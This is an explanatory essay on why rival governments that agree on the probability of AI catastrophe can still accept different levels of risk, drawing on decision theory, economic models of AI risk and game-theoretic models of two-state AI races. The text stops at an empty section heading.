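# Why rival states can agree on the probability of AI catastrophe and still disagree on how much risk to accept

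## Why agreeing on a probability does not settle what to do

Two rival governments can accept the same estimate of how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe, on the same evidence, and one may still go ahead while the other holds back. Catastrophe here means that people lose control over AI, or that some other AI disaster harms every state, including the one that caused it. Many researchers and officials think this could happen, but governments that pursue advanced AI also expect economic and military gains from it. Each government's decision therefore depends not only on the probability of catastrophe but also on how much it stands to gain, lose, or give up by waiting. The United States and China lead the field and regard each other as rivals, so a decision by either to slow down also depends partly on what it expects the other to do.

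### Beliefs and values

Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, separates how likely an outcome is from how much an agent wants it. Expected utility theory, its orthodox form, represents the strength of that desire with a number called a utility. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to it, and a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the theory its best-known form in 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that Savage distinguished states of the world, which the agent has beliefs about but cannot control and is unsure of, from outcomes, which the agent desires to different degrees. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, one probability function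 and one utility function together represent them.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows why a probability alone does not determine a choice. A walker thinks the chance of rain is 60% and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. If staying dry with the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry without the umbrella 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5 and leaving it 4, so the walker should take it. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, taking the umbrella has an expected value of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The chance of rain and the ranking of the outcomes are the same in both cases, but the better choice changes because the sizes of the gaps between the outcomes' values are different.

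In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their revised probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then the revised probabilities are equal. Common knowledge is a strong condition, because it requires each person to know the other's figure, to know that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. In Aumann's example, two people begin by thinking every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and each privately sees one toss. If one sees heads and the other sees tails, they put the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds and one third respectively. When they announce these figures, both can work out that the tosses came up once each way, and both move to one half. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, they may have to exchange figures for several rounds, but the figures eventually become equal.

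Rival governments would find the conditions of Aumann's agreement theorem hard to meet. Aumann noted that announcing a figure makes it common knowledge only if the two parties trust each other, and a government that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to overstate the danger. Even if the governments met the conditions, the theorem would imply only that they agree on the probability. Its proof does not involve utilities, so they could still want different things.

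The economist Michael Bacharach later extended the result from beliefs to actions by adding a condition. *Agreeing on Decisions* (2013) explains that agents whose actions are common knowledge must act alike if they are "like-minded", meaning that the same information would lead each of them to the same action. (Their way of deciding must also satisfy a consistency requirement, the Sure-Thing Principle.) Governments with different stakes are not like-minded, so the extension does not apply to them.

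### Acceptable risk

Engineers and psychologists who studied hazardous technologies also found that the probability of harm does not by itself determine whether a risk is acceptable. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from accident statistics how much risk a society will accept in return for a benefit. He suggested that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, that people judge other risks against the death rate from disease, and that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit.

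In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalysed Starr's data and could not reproduce his third-power relationship between risk and benefit. Their fitted curves gave an exponent of 1.8 for voluntary activities and about 6 for involuntary ones, though the second figure came from only three usable points. They concluded that no such simple law was likely to exist. Their more general objection, which matters more for governments and AI, was that accident records show the actual level of a risk but not how people perceived the risks and benefits when they made their choices. A society that tolerates a dangerous activity may value its benefits highly, or may not know the danger.

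Starr's broader idea, that the risk people will bear depends on what they get for it, survives this criticism. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) took it further in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They argued that no level of risk is acceptable in itself, because people accept or reject options, which have benefits and alternatives as well as risks. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) gave the example of a driver who may accept the extra danger of passing a slow car because it brings a benefit. The same driver may put off a trip home until well after the bars close because waiting is little trouble. Fischhoff thought people might do best to avoid the phrase "acceptable level of risk" because it so easily hides this context.

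The phrase "acceptable risk" is still useful if its context is stated. A government's acceptable risk is then the level of risk it will bear to get the benefits of a risky course of action. That risk may not be acceptable to everyone exposed to it. Fischhoff himself proposed a far stricter test for technologies, that the benefits should outweigh the risks for every member of society. An AI catastrophe would harm many states that had no say in the decision and no share in the expected gains.

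### The break-even risk

Simple algebra turns acceptable risk into a number. Suppose a government must choose between going ahead with advanced AI and holding back. Going ahead is worth G if it goes well and minus L if it ends in catastrophe. Holding back is worth H. If the probability of catastrophe from going ahead is p, the expected utility of going ahead is

(1 − p) × G − p × L

and the government prefers it to holding back when this sum is greater than H. Collecting the terms in p gives the condition

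p < (G − H) / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which the two courses are equally good for that government. The government goes ahead if the probability is below the break-even risk and holds back if it is above. The table shows the break-even risk for two imaginary states that agree the probability of catastrophe is 10%.

| | G | H | L | Break-even risk | Choice at 10% |
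|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 100 | 40 | 100 | 30% | Goes ahead |
| State B | 100 | 40 | 900 | 6% | Holds back |
| State B, fearing to fall behind | 100 | −20 | 900 | 12% | Goes ahead |

For State B, going ahead is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 900 = 0. Holding back is worth 40, so B holds back. If B then fears that its rival will overtake it, and the value of holding back drops to −20, B goes ahead, even though it considers catastrophe as likely and as bad as before.

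An agreed probability can settle what to do if it is below or above both A's and B's break-even risks. With break-even risks of 30% and 6%, both would go ahead at 3% and hold back at 40%. They would disagree only if the estimate fell between 6% and 30%.

Without further assumptions, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one agent's utilities cannot be compared with another's, because each agent's scale has its own zero and unit. The 900 in B's row of the table means that B puts the cost of catastrophe at nine times what it would gain by winning safely, while A puts the two level. It does not mean that B would suffer nine times as much as A. The two governments' break-even risks can be compared, because they are probabilities and do not depend on the choice of scale. Multiplying all three of a government's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each,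 leaves its break-even risk unchanged.

As L grows without limit, the break-even risk shrinks towards zero, and a government that considered catastrophe infinitely bad would refuse any chance of it. Standard theory rules out such preferences with the Continuity axiom, under which no outcome is so bad that an agent would refuse every gamble that includes it, however small its probability. Many people say they would never risk their lives for $10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. It is open to dispute whether the loss of everyone's life is just a larger case of the same kind. At the other extreme, a government that considered holding back worse than catastrophe would have a break-even risk above 100%, so it would go ahead whatever the estimated probability of catastrophe.

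### Four sources of difference

Two governments with the same estimate of the probability of catastrophe can still accept different levels of risk for at least four reasons, each of which affects the formula differently.

Risk tolerance is the willingness to risk large losses for large gains when the probabilities are fixed. It affects how far apart a state places the three values. Daniel Bernoulli observed in 1738 that a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, while a pauper may not, though the odds and the prize are the same. Similarly, a cautious government may see little difference between a good result and a very good one, but a great difference between a tolerable result and ruin. This puts H close to G and minus L far below both, so the government's break-even risk is low.

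A state's concern for its power relative to its rival's mainly affects H. If the rival presses on, a state that holds back comes second, and H falls as the winner's advantage grows. That advantage is how much better it is to build the decisive AI system first than second. It lowered H for State B. The same concern can raise G if a government values victory for the power it gives over the rival as well as for the wealth it brings.

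Regime survival, a government's or leader's hold on power, can change any of the three terms. Leaders who expect to fall from power if the country drops behind will value holding back less than the country as a whole would. Leaders who fear that powerful AI would loosen their control even if it worked as intended will assign a lower G to success. Leaders for whom losing office is close to the worst possible outcome may also see less difference than their citizens do between a lost race and a catastrophe.

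The fourth source is the time horizon, how far ahead gains and losses count in a leader's decision. Economists express it as a discount rate, the yearly rate at which future gains and losses lose weight. With its original figures, State B has a break-even risk of 6%. If the gains from AI come at once but the catastrophe would come twenty years later, a discount rate of 5% a year reduces the loss of 900 to about 340 in today's terms. The break-even risk rises to about 14%, so B goes ahead at the agreed probability of 10%. If most of the gains were distant and the danger near, a short horizon would instead favour caution.

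Different causes can also produce the same break-even risk. B's rose to 12% when its H fell to −20, but it would also have risen to 12% if H had stayed at 40 and B had lowered its estimate of the loss from 900 to 400. An assurance that the rival was also holding back might change B's mind in the first case, but it would do nothing in the second, because B's view of holding back had not changed.

### What two governments must share to agree on a probability

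Two governments that both put the risk of AI catastrophe at 10% agree on the probability only if they are estimating the same event over the same period and assuming the same course of action.

Two governments may both put the risk of AI catastrophe at 10% and still be estimating different things, because they may have different events, periods or actions in mind. The event might be human extinction, a permanent loss of control, or any AI disaster that kills more than some number of people, and the estimates for these could differ widely. The period matters because a 10% risk per year compounds to about 65% over ten years, far more than a 10% risk per decade. The action is the easiest to overlook. In expected utility theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, each probability is the chance of an outcome supposing that the agent takes a particular action. One government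 may be estimating the chance of catastrophe if both states develop AI at full speed, while the other may be estimating the chance if it alone proceeds, with its own engineers and precautions.

This third requirement affects the decision directly, because holding back seldom removes the danger. Suppose both governments agree that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if B joins the race and 5% if B stays out and A proceeds alone. As before, staying out is worth 40 to B if all goes well and −900 in a catastrophe. H is then 0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 900, or −7, and B's break-even risk is just under 11%. The agreed 10% is below that, so B joins, even though it does not fear coming second and joining doubles the risk to everyone. If B's restraint made no difference to the chance of catastrophe, B would have even less reason to hold back. The models of two-state races discussed later make each state's choice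 depend on the other's in this way.

### The identification problem

An observer cannot work out a government's estimate of the risk from the fact that it is racing. Under the formula, racing is evidence that p lies below the government's break-even risk, but the observer knows neither figure. State A, which believes the risk is 10% and puts the loss at 100, goes ahead. A third government with the same G and H, which believes the risk is 1% and puts the loss at 1,500, also goes ahead. Compared with holding back, going ahead offers each of them an expected gain a little under four times the expected loss, so an observer who sees only that both are racing cannot tell which believes the risk is 10% and which believes it is 1%.

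Decision theorists call a general form of this difficulty the identification problem. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, illustrates it with a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover within the year. She is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her in either event, her indifference implies that she puts his chance of recovery at 90%. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If it is then worth three times as much to her, the same indifference implies a belief of 75%, and if nine times as much, 50%. Tsakas shows that, for any set of preferences over such bets, different beliefs with utilities rescaled to compensate predict exactly the same choices.

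Savage's theory yields a unique set of beliefs only because it assumes that the value of an outcome does not depend on the state in which it occurs. That assumption is fair for small bets on a coin but poor for an AI catastrophe, which would change the value of nearly everything else. Savage admitted in a letter to Aumann that the assumption was a serious problem, and said he would live with it until someone found something better.

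Some theorists have replied that the problem is harmless, since an analyst who only wants to predict choices can use any of the equivalent pairs of beliefs and utilities. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, answers that people often want to know the beliefs themselves, as an investor does who asks a property expert where prices are heading. Rival states also have a reason to know each other's beliefs. If a government races because it thinks the danger is small, evidence of a greater danger may slow it down. If it already accepts a large danger, more such evidence will change little, and a rival that wants restraint must change what the government expects to gain by racing or lose by waiting.

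Tsakas proposes getting around this problem with a proxy, a second fact that is related to the first but that the person has no stake in once the first is known. In the example, the proxy is whether the husband received a trial drug or a placebo. The wife's bets on the proxy, given each possible state of his health, reveal her belief about his recovery. The method is sound on its own assumptions but hard to apply to governments and AI, since some of the bets would have to pay out after a catastrophe, when the winnings might be impossible to collect or spend. Official statements are a poor substitute, because a government that intends to race has a reason to call the danger small whatever it believes. Economists avoid the difficulty by assuming a probability in a model and asking how much risk a given set of values would justify.

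## Economic models of how much AI risk to accept

Several models calculate how much AI risk a single planner should accept on everyone's behalf to maximize total welfare. The models include no rival, so two planners who agree on the probability of catastrophe can disagree about how much risk to accept only if they differ in their values or in what they expect AI to bring. Catastrophe in these models means human extinction, though governments worry about other disasters too.

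### When to stop

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a yearly risk of extinction, δ. A planner chooses the number of years, T, to run the AI. At growth rate g, consumption grows by a factor of e^(gT) over that time, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, after which the survivors' consumption stays constant forever.

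Running the AI for one more year raises everyone's consumption by g, but with probability δ it costs everyone their lives. The planner should therefore continue until

v(c) = g / δ

where c is consumption per person and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at 6 for the average American today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 on typical US estimates and average consumption is around $40,000. As people get richer v rises, since further purchases matter less to them and being alive to enjoy what they have matters more. With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, g/δ is 10, so the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

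How soon that happens depends on the risk-aversion coefficient, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and utility can grow without limit. If γ is 2, the dollar is worth a quarter as much, and utility cannot rise above a fixed limit. On Jones's scale, the average American now has a utility of 6 a year, and at γ = 2 even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. A planner with a high γ therefore has little to gain from gambling on great wealth. The table gives Jones's results.

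| γ | Years of AI use at δ = 1% | Growth in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted | Choice at δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | Stops at once |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% | Stops at once |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% | Stops at once |

All three planners believe the risk is 1% a year, and all three run the AI at first. After five years, the planner with γ = 1 would keep running it for another 35 years, while the other two would have stopped.

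At a yearly risk of 2%, g/δ is only 5, which is below the current value of a year of life, so none of the planners would start. Jones sets this value, v, at 6 for every γ, so all the planners refuse AI once the yearly risk exceeds about 1.7%. As with States A and B, they no longer disagree when the estimated risk is high enough.

A lower risk estimate would make both planners more willing to proceed, but it can also widen their disagreement. If the yearly risk were 0.5%, then under Jones's formula the planner with γ = 1 would run the AI for 140 years and accept a total risk of about 50%, while the planner with γ = 2 would stop after 11 years, at about 5%. Jones describes the yearly risks of 1% and 2% as made up for illustration, so these patterns matter more than the exact percentages.

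### Richer and poorer countries

The value of a year of life is lower, relative to consumption, for people who consume less. Jones infers that poor people would take bigger gambles with their lives to reach a much higher standard of living. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), he suggests that poorer countries may therefore tolerate more AI risk than the United States.

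The stopping rule shows how much income alone could change the risk a country accepts. At γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of the US average. At a yearly risk of 2%, the United States would stop at once, but a country that consumed less than about 86% of the US average would continue. At 1%, every country with γ = 2 would stop when its consumption reached 1.57 times today's US level. The United States would get there in 4.5 years and accept a total risk of about 4%. A country that started at half the US level would need about 11 years and accept a total risk of about 11%, even with the same γ and the same estimate of the danger.

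This reasoning suggests that China, where people consume much less on average than Americans, would accept more risk. It is weak evidence, though, because the formula breaks down at low incomes. Below about 29% of US consumption, v falls under 1, meaning that a year of life is worth less to people than what they consume in that year. Jones notes, following the economist Sherwin Rosen, that this makes little sense, since people have to be alive to consume anything. Below a seventh of the US level, the formula implies that life is worse than death.

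The comparison also assumes that AI is the only source of growth. A poorer country can often grow quickly by adopting technology that richer countries already have, so it gives up less by holding back on AI. If AI did deliver 10% growth, a country half as rich as the United States would reach today's US level in about seven years, and its people would then be as reluctant to gamble as Americans are now.

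### A single decision to go ahead

The stopping rule works only if people can switch AI off and keep what they have gained, which they cannot do in Jones's second model. The planner decides once whether to adopt AI, and everyone faces the whole extinction risk at that moment. If humanity survives, consumption grows at 10% a year instead of 2%. Setting the value of catastrophe to zero in the earlier formula gives the break-even risk.

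The break-even risk is 35% with γ just above 1, 4.9% at γ = 2 and 1.9% at γ = 3. If all three planners agreed that the risk was 10%, the first would go ahead and the other two would hold back. Those two would still hold back if AI made consumption infinite at once, because their break-even risks would rise only to 7.1% and 2.6%. With γ at 1 or below, a planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, a result that Jones finds unappealing.

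Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that the acceptable risk falls even more steeply as γ rises. They define transformative AI as AI that could do every economically valuable task better than people, and compare growth of up to 40% a year with it to 1.75% without it. At 30% growth and a discount rate of 3%, their planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of up to about 45% if γ is 1, 0.28% if γ is 1.5, and 0.001% if γ is 2. They regard 1.5 as realistic and conclude that the planner should refuse AI unless it is almost completely safe.

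At γ = 2, Growiec and Prettner's figure is thousands of times lower than Jones's, even though they assume faster growth. Most of the gap comes from the value each model assigns to life at today's consumption. Growiec and Prettner set utility at zero for a person at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. On Jones's measure, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption at γ = 1.5 and about 47,000 at γ = 2. Jones uses 6, based on US estimates of the value of life, so his break-even risks of a few per cent have a better basis than Growiec and Prettner's 0.28%. In both models, the acceptable risk still drops sharply once γ rises above 1.

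γ may not measure how people feel about extinction. In these models, the same number describes how much people dislike financial gambles, how evenly they like to spread their spending over time, and how willing they are to risk human extinction. Growiec and Prettner warn that nobody knows whether these attitudes go together. They also point out that humanity can replace individuals who die but cannot recover from extinction, which is a reason to fear a risk of everyone dying together more than an equal but separate risk to each person. Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider the first worse, which would lower the risk they would accept. The models show that a difference in risk tolerance is enough to produce opposite choices, but a government's γ, even if someone could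 measure it, might be a poor guide to its attitude to extinction.

Planners who accept a large risk may still pay a great deal to reduce it. The planner in Growiec and Prettner's model who would accept a 45% risk would also give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) ran 10 million simulations in which the risk without safety spending was between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged about 8% of GDP, although it was zero in a third of the simulations. Two governments that disagree about whether to go ahead with AI development could therefore both want to spend far more on safety.

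### Longer lives

The planners' choices change if they expect AI to save lives as well as raise incomes. In Jones's one-off model, if AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200. The break-even risk then rises from 4.9% to 29% at γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% at γ = 3. Unlike extra consumption, extra years of life do not lose value as they accumulate, and Jones describes them as being in the same units as extinction risk. At an agreed probability of 10%, all three planners would go ahead. Two governments with the same γ could also make opposite choices at 10% if only one expected AI to extend lives.

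Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves consumption out and counts years of life for people who are alive now. Bostrom, a philosopher known for earlier work on the danger of human extinction, supposes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could cure diseases and reverse ageing. If it brought everyone's death rate down to that of a healthy 20-year-old, average remaining life expectancy would rise from about 40 years to about 1,400. Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone. Launching it immediately, instead of never, then increases life expectancy if

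(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. With quality of life included, the condition becomes

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after.

The 97% is a break-even risk, not an estimate of the danger or advice to launch at that level of risk. It applies only if the alternative is never to build superintelligence and a life of 1,400 years is worth 35 times as much as one of 40. It also depends heavily on the medical forecast. If life expectancy rose only from 40 years to 60, with no change in quality, the break-even risk would be 33%. If life also became twice as good, it would be 67%. Two governments that agreed on a 50% risk of extinction could therefore make opposite choices if one expected a cure for ageing and the other expected only 20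 extra years of the same quality.

Risk aversion matters much less in Bostrom's model than in Jones's models. Bostrom takes a coefficient of 0.26 for gambles over years of life from research in health economics. Applying it to the choice between building superintelligence now and never building it lowers the break-even risk only from 97% to about 93%. But the coefficient is based on choices people made with ordinary lifespans in mind, so it may be a poor guide to how they would value centuries of life.

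Bostrom also finds that the best date for superintelligence is earlier for people who are old, sick or poor than for people who are healthy and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. This gives poorer countries another reason to accept more risk. Their younger populations narrow the gap with rich countries in average remaining years of life, but Bostrom thinks they do not close it. Ageing leaders also have a personal reason to want superintelligence sooner, which matters for theories of how leaders decide.

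### Waiting and discounting

A government can usually delay launching AI rather than choose between now and never. In Bostrom's next model, safety research lowers the risk each year, while people go on dying of other causes. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the planner should launch once the risk has fallen to about 19%, however high it was at the start. From a starting risk of 50%, that takes about nine years. The planner has the same values as in the now-or-never model, but the acceptable risk drops from 97% to 19% because waiting makes AI safer. A government that expects safety research to keep reducing the risk should therefore accept less risk today than one that thinks further research would achieve little.

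Changing the discount rate can make the launch date earlier or later. The table shows the highest risk at which the planner in Bostrom's model would launch instead of waiting, with the risk still falling by 10% a year.

| | No discounting | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Life after launch as good as now | 19% | 15% |
| Life after launch twice as good | 19% | 25% |

If superintelligence only lengthens life, a planner who discounts the future waits for the risk to fall, because most of the benefit lies centuries ahead and discounting shrinks it far more than it shrinks the danger of dying soon. If superintelligence also makes life much better from the start, the same planner launches earlier to avoid delaying the improvement.

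Growiec and Prettner's results illustrate the earlier point that a short time horizon favours caution about an immediate danger but not about a distant one. With γ = 1 and 30% growth, raising the discount rate from 1% to 5% cuts the acceptable risk of immediate extinction from 69% to 34%. If extinction is instead certain but delayed, the planner goes ahead at a discount rate of 1% only if extinction is at least 85 years away, while at 5% about 30 years is enough.

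### Whose lives count, and who decides

Bostrom's calculations leave out everyone who has not yet been born, but Jones's formulas can include them. In those formulas, if AI does not extend lives, the break-even risk falls towards zero as the planner comes to value future generations almost as much as the present one, even if AI would make consumption infinite. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the break-even risk to more than 90%, because future people would live longer too. Counting future generations therefore makes a planner more cautious only if AI would do little for their health.

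In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that even people alive today want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. Many also care whether humanity continues, and he doubts they would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in exchange for living to 1,000. He argues that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He also thinks limiting the analysis to existing people lets Bostrom disown its reckless implications.

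Bostrom answered similar criticism in a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong. He said he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, and had studied it as one part of a more complex one. He added that it describes governments less badly than equal concern for all possible future people does, since governments spend much more on the current population than on preventing climate change or managing nuclear waste. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The critic is right, and a government that attaches even modest value to humanity's survival considers catastrophe a greater loss than Bostrom's planner does, so it accepts less risk.

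A government also differs from a planner for humanity in whose gains it counts. Population size cancels out of Jones's stopping rule because each person shares equally in the growth and the danger. A government that cared only about its own citizens would therefore accept the same risk as the planner if AI's benefits spread evenly across the world. If the country that led in AI kept most of the benefits, its government would accept more risk than the planner would, and countries that faced the danger but gained little would accept less.

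The people who decide how much AI risk to accept may not share the public's attitude to risk. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to decide, and think these people's careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk. In the SIEPR article, Jones says much the same of AI entrepreneurs. If they are right, a country could take risks that most of its people would refuse.

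Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives. A badly designed pause could push development into secret programmes or less cooperative states. If he had to turn his findings into practical advice, he would suggest moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment, when safety work might achieve most. A planner without rivals could do that without any strategic disadvantage, but a government in a close race might lose its lead during the pause. Jones's models leave out such competition as well, and his 2025 presentation lists how to think about race dynamics among its closing open questions.

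## Models of two states racing under a shared risk

A planner who acts for all of humanity can stop when the danger outgrows the benefit, but a government with a rival must also consider what the rival will do if it stops, and whether stopping would make anyone safer. Game theory is the mathematics of such choices, where each player's result depends on what the others choose. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Several recent models apply this method to AI, with opposite results on whether fear of a shared catastrophe would make two rivals stop.

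### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

Political scientists disagreed about the importance of relative position long before anyone applied the question to AI. Liberal institutionalists thought that international institutions could help states cooperate for mutual gain. Realists, who stress that no world government protects states from one another, found this too hopeful. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), the realist Joseph Grieco argued that the institutionalists had misunderstood why this condition, known as anarchy, discourages cooperation. In his view, a state may refuse a beneficial deal if its partner would gain more and could later use the extra power against it.

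Grieco put this into a utility function. Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of student notes, gives it in a form equivalent to

U = V − k(R − V)

where V is the state's own gain, R is the rival's gain, and k is how much the state cares about the gap. If a deal brings a state 10 and its rival 15, the state accepts it at k = 1, when U is 5, and refuses it at k = 3, when U is −5.

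Under the formula, raising k makes a state value victory more and defeat less, but does not change how it values a catastrophe that harms both states equally. Suppose that winning the AI race is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and that a catastrophe is worth −100 to each. A state with k = 0 values victory at 100, defeat at 0 and catastrophe at −100. At k = 1, it values victory at 200 and defeat at −100, but catastrophe still at −100, so it now considers defeat as bad as catastrophe.

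Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation most when only two states compete. It can turn their relations into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. The concern has much less effect if the two states' own gains did not already put them in a prisoner's dilemma, and the effect weakens further as more states compete. The AI race is close to the two-state case because two countries are well ahead of the rest.

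*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) explains states' concern about relative gains by their circumstances rather than their preferences. A state has reason to worry about a rival's larger gain if the rival could use it to wage war without unacceptable losses. The gap matters much less if the losses would make war not worth fighting. On this account, two governments with identical values could still differ in how much they fear losing the AI race, because a state that could deter an attack even after losing would have less to fear than one that could not.

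Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated these results in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and that Powell's model was constructive but left out other reasons to care about relative gains. Snidal answered with a further proof that the effect shrinks as the number of states grows. A later commentary, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), recommends Powell's framework and argues that the usual contrast hides the fact that dividing a good between two sides is always relative. First place in an AI race is a good of this kind because only one state can have it, whereas neither state can have safety from an AI catastrophe without the other.

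### Enmity between AI developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of an AI race and uses "enmity" to mean concern for relative position. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

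A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the team's enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team with enmity above 1 would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, a case that Armstrong and his co-authors left out.

If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. It falls to 33% at an enmity of 0.75 and to zero at 0.5. Every team in the model knows exactly how dangerous each shortcut is, so enmity changes how much risk the teams accept without changing their estimates of the danger.

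Adding teams raises the chance of disaster in this version of the model, from 50% with two teams to 80% with five. Snidal's result might suggest the reverse, but Armstrong's teams feel the same enmity towards every rival however many there are. Each team also has less reason to be careful in a crowded race, because its own shortcuts cause a disaster only if it wins, and it is less likely to win. Making everyone's capabilities public can also increase the risk. With two teams and the same values, it raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because the leader cuts corners whenever it sees a rival close behind.

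### Two thresholds for pausing

In Armstrong's model, a single number, enmity, measures how bad defeat is compared with disaster, and the teams choose how careful to be on a sliding scale. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) measures the winner's advantage and the harm from catastrophe separately, and gives two states a simpler choice, to race or to pause. Pausing means halting long enough to make the AI safe, after which a state can still win. If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI and ruining both countries, a risk that a pausing state avoids if it wins. Roussel and colleagues chose 15% after looking at surveys of AI researchers.

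A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Catastrophe is worth −C to both states, so C measures how bad catastrophe is relative to the value of a safe victory. State A, which judged the loss from catastrophe to be as large as the gain from victory, has a C of 1, and State B has a C of 9.

The chance of winning depends on the capability gap, Δ, and on technological uncertainty, σ. If both states make the same choice, the leading state wins with probability

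P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

which is one half when the two are equal. A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B is the risk from racing divided by σ. With a risk of 15% and σ at 0.1, B is 1.5 and the odds rise about 4.5-fold, from even to 82%. The table shows what follows for one of two equally capable states.

| | Chance that it wins safely | Chance of catastrophe |
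|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 0% |
| It races, the rival pauses | 69.5% | 12.3% |
| It pauses, the rival races | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| Both race | 42.5% | 15% |

Suppose the winner takes everything, so that W is 1 and a safe defeat is worth nothing. Against a pausing rival, racing adds 19.5 percentage points to a state's chance of winning safely and 12.3 points to the chance of catastrophe. Racing is worth the risk if C is below 19.5/12.3, or about 1.6.

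Against a racing rival, racing adds 24.3 points to the chance of a safe victory but only 2.74 points to the chance of catastrophe, since the rival would probably have won and taken the same risk anyway. A state therefore races unless C is above about 8.9. In general, for a state whose chance of winning is P when both make the same choice, and with p as the risk from racing, the two thresholds are

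C = (W/p) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

against a pausing rival, and

C = ((1 − p) × W/p) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

against a racing one.

If the two states are equally capable and have the same C, both race when C is below 1.6, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Both pause when C is above 8.9, which they call Safe Harmony. Between 1.6 and 8.9, which they call Trust, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race. Both prefer a shared pause, but either may race because it suspects the other will.

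In the fourth outcome, Subversion, the leading state pauses and the weaker one races. If both states have the same C, this requires a capability gap. If the leader would win 90% of the time when both make the same choice, Subversion occurs at any C between about 1.0 and 3.7. The leader can pause and still win two times in three, while the weaker state raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33% by racing when the leader pauses. Two governments with the same values and the same estimate of the risk can make opposite choices because one of them is behind.

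### Pairing states with different costs of catastrophe

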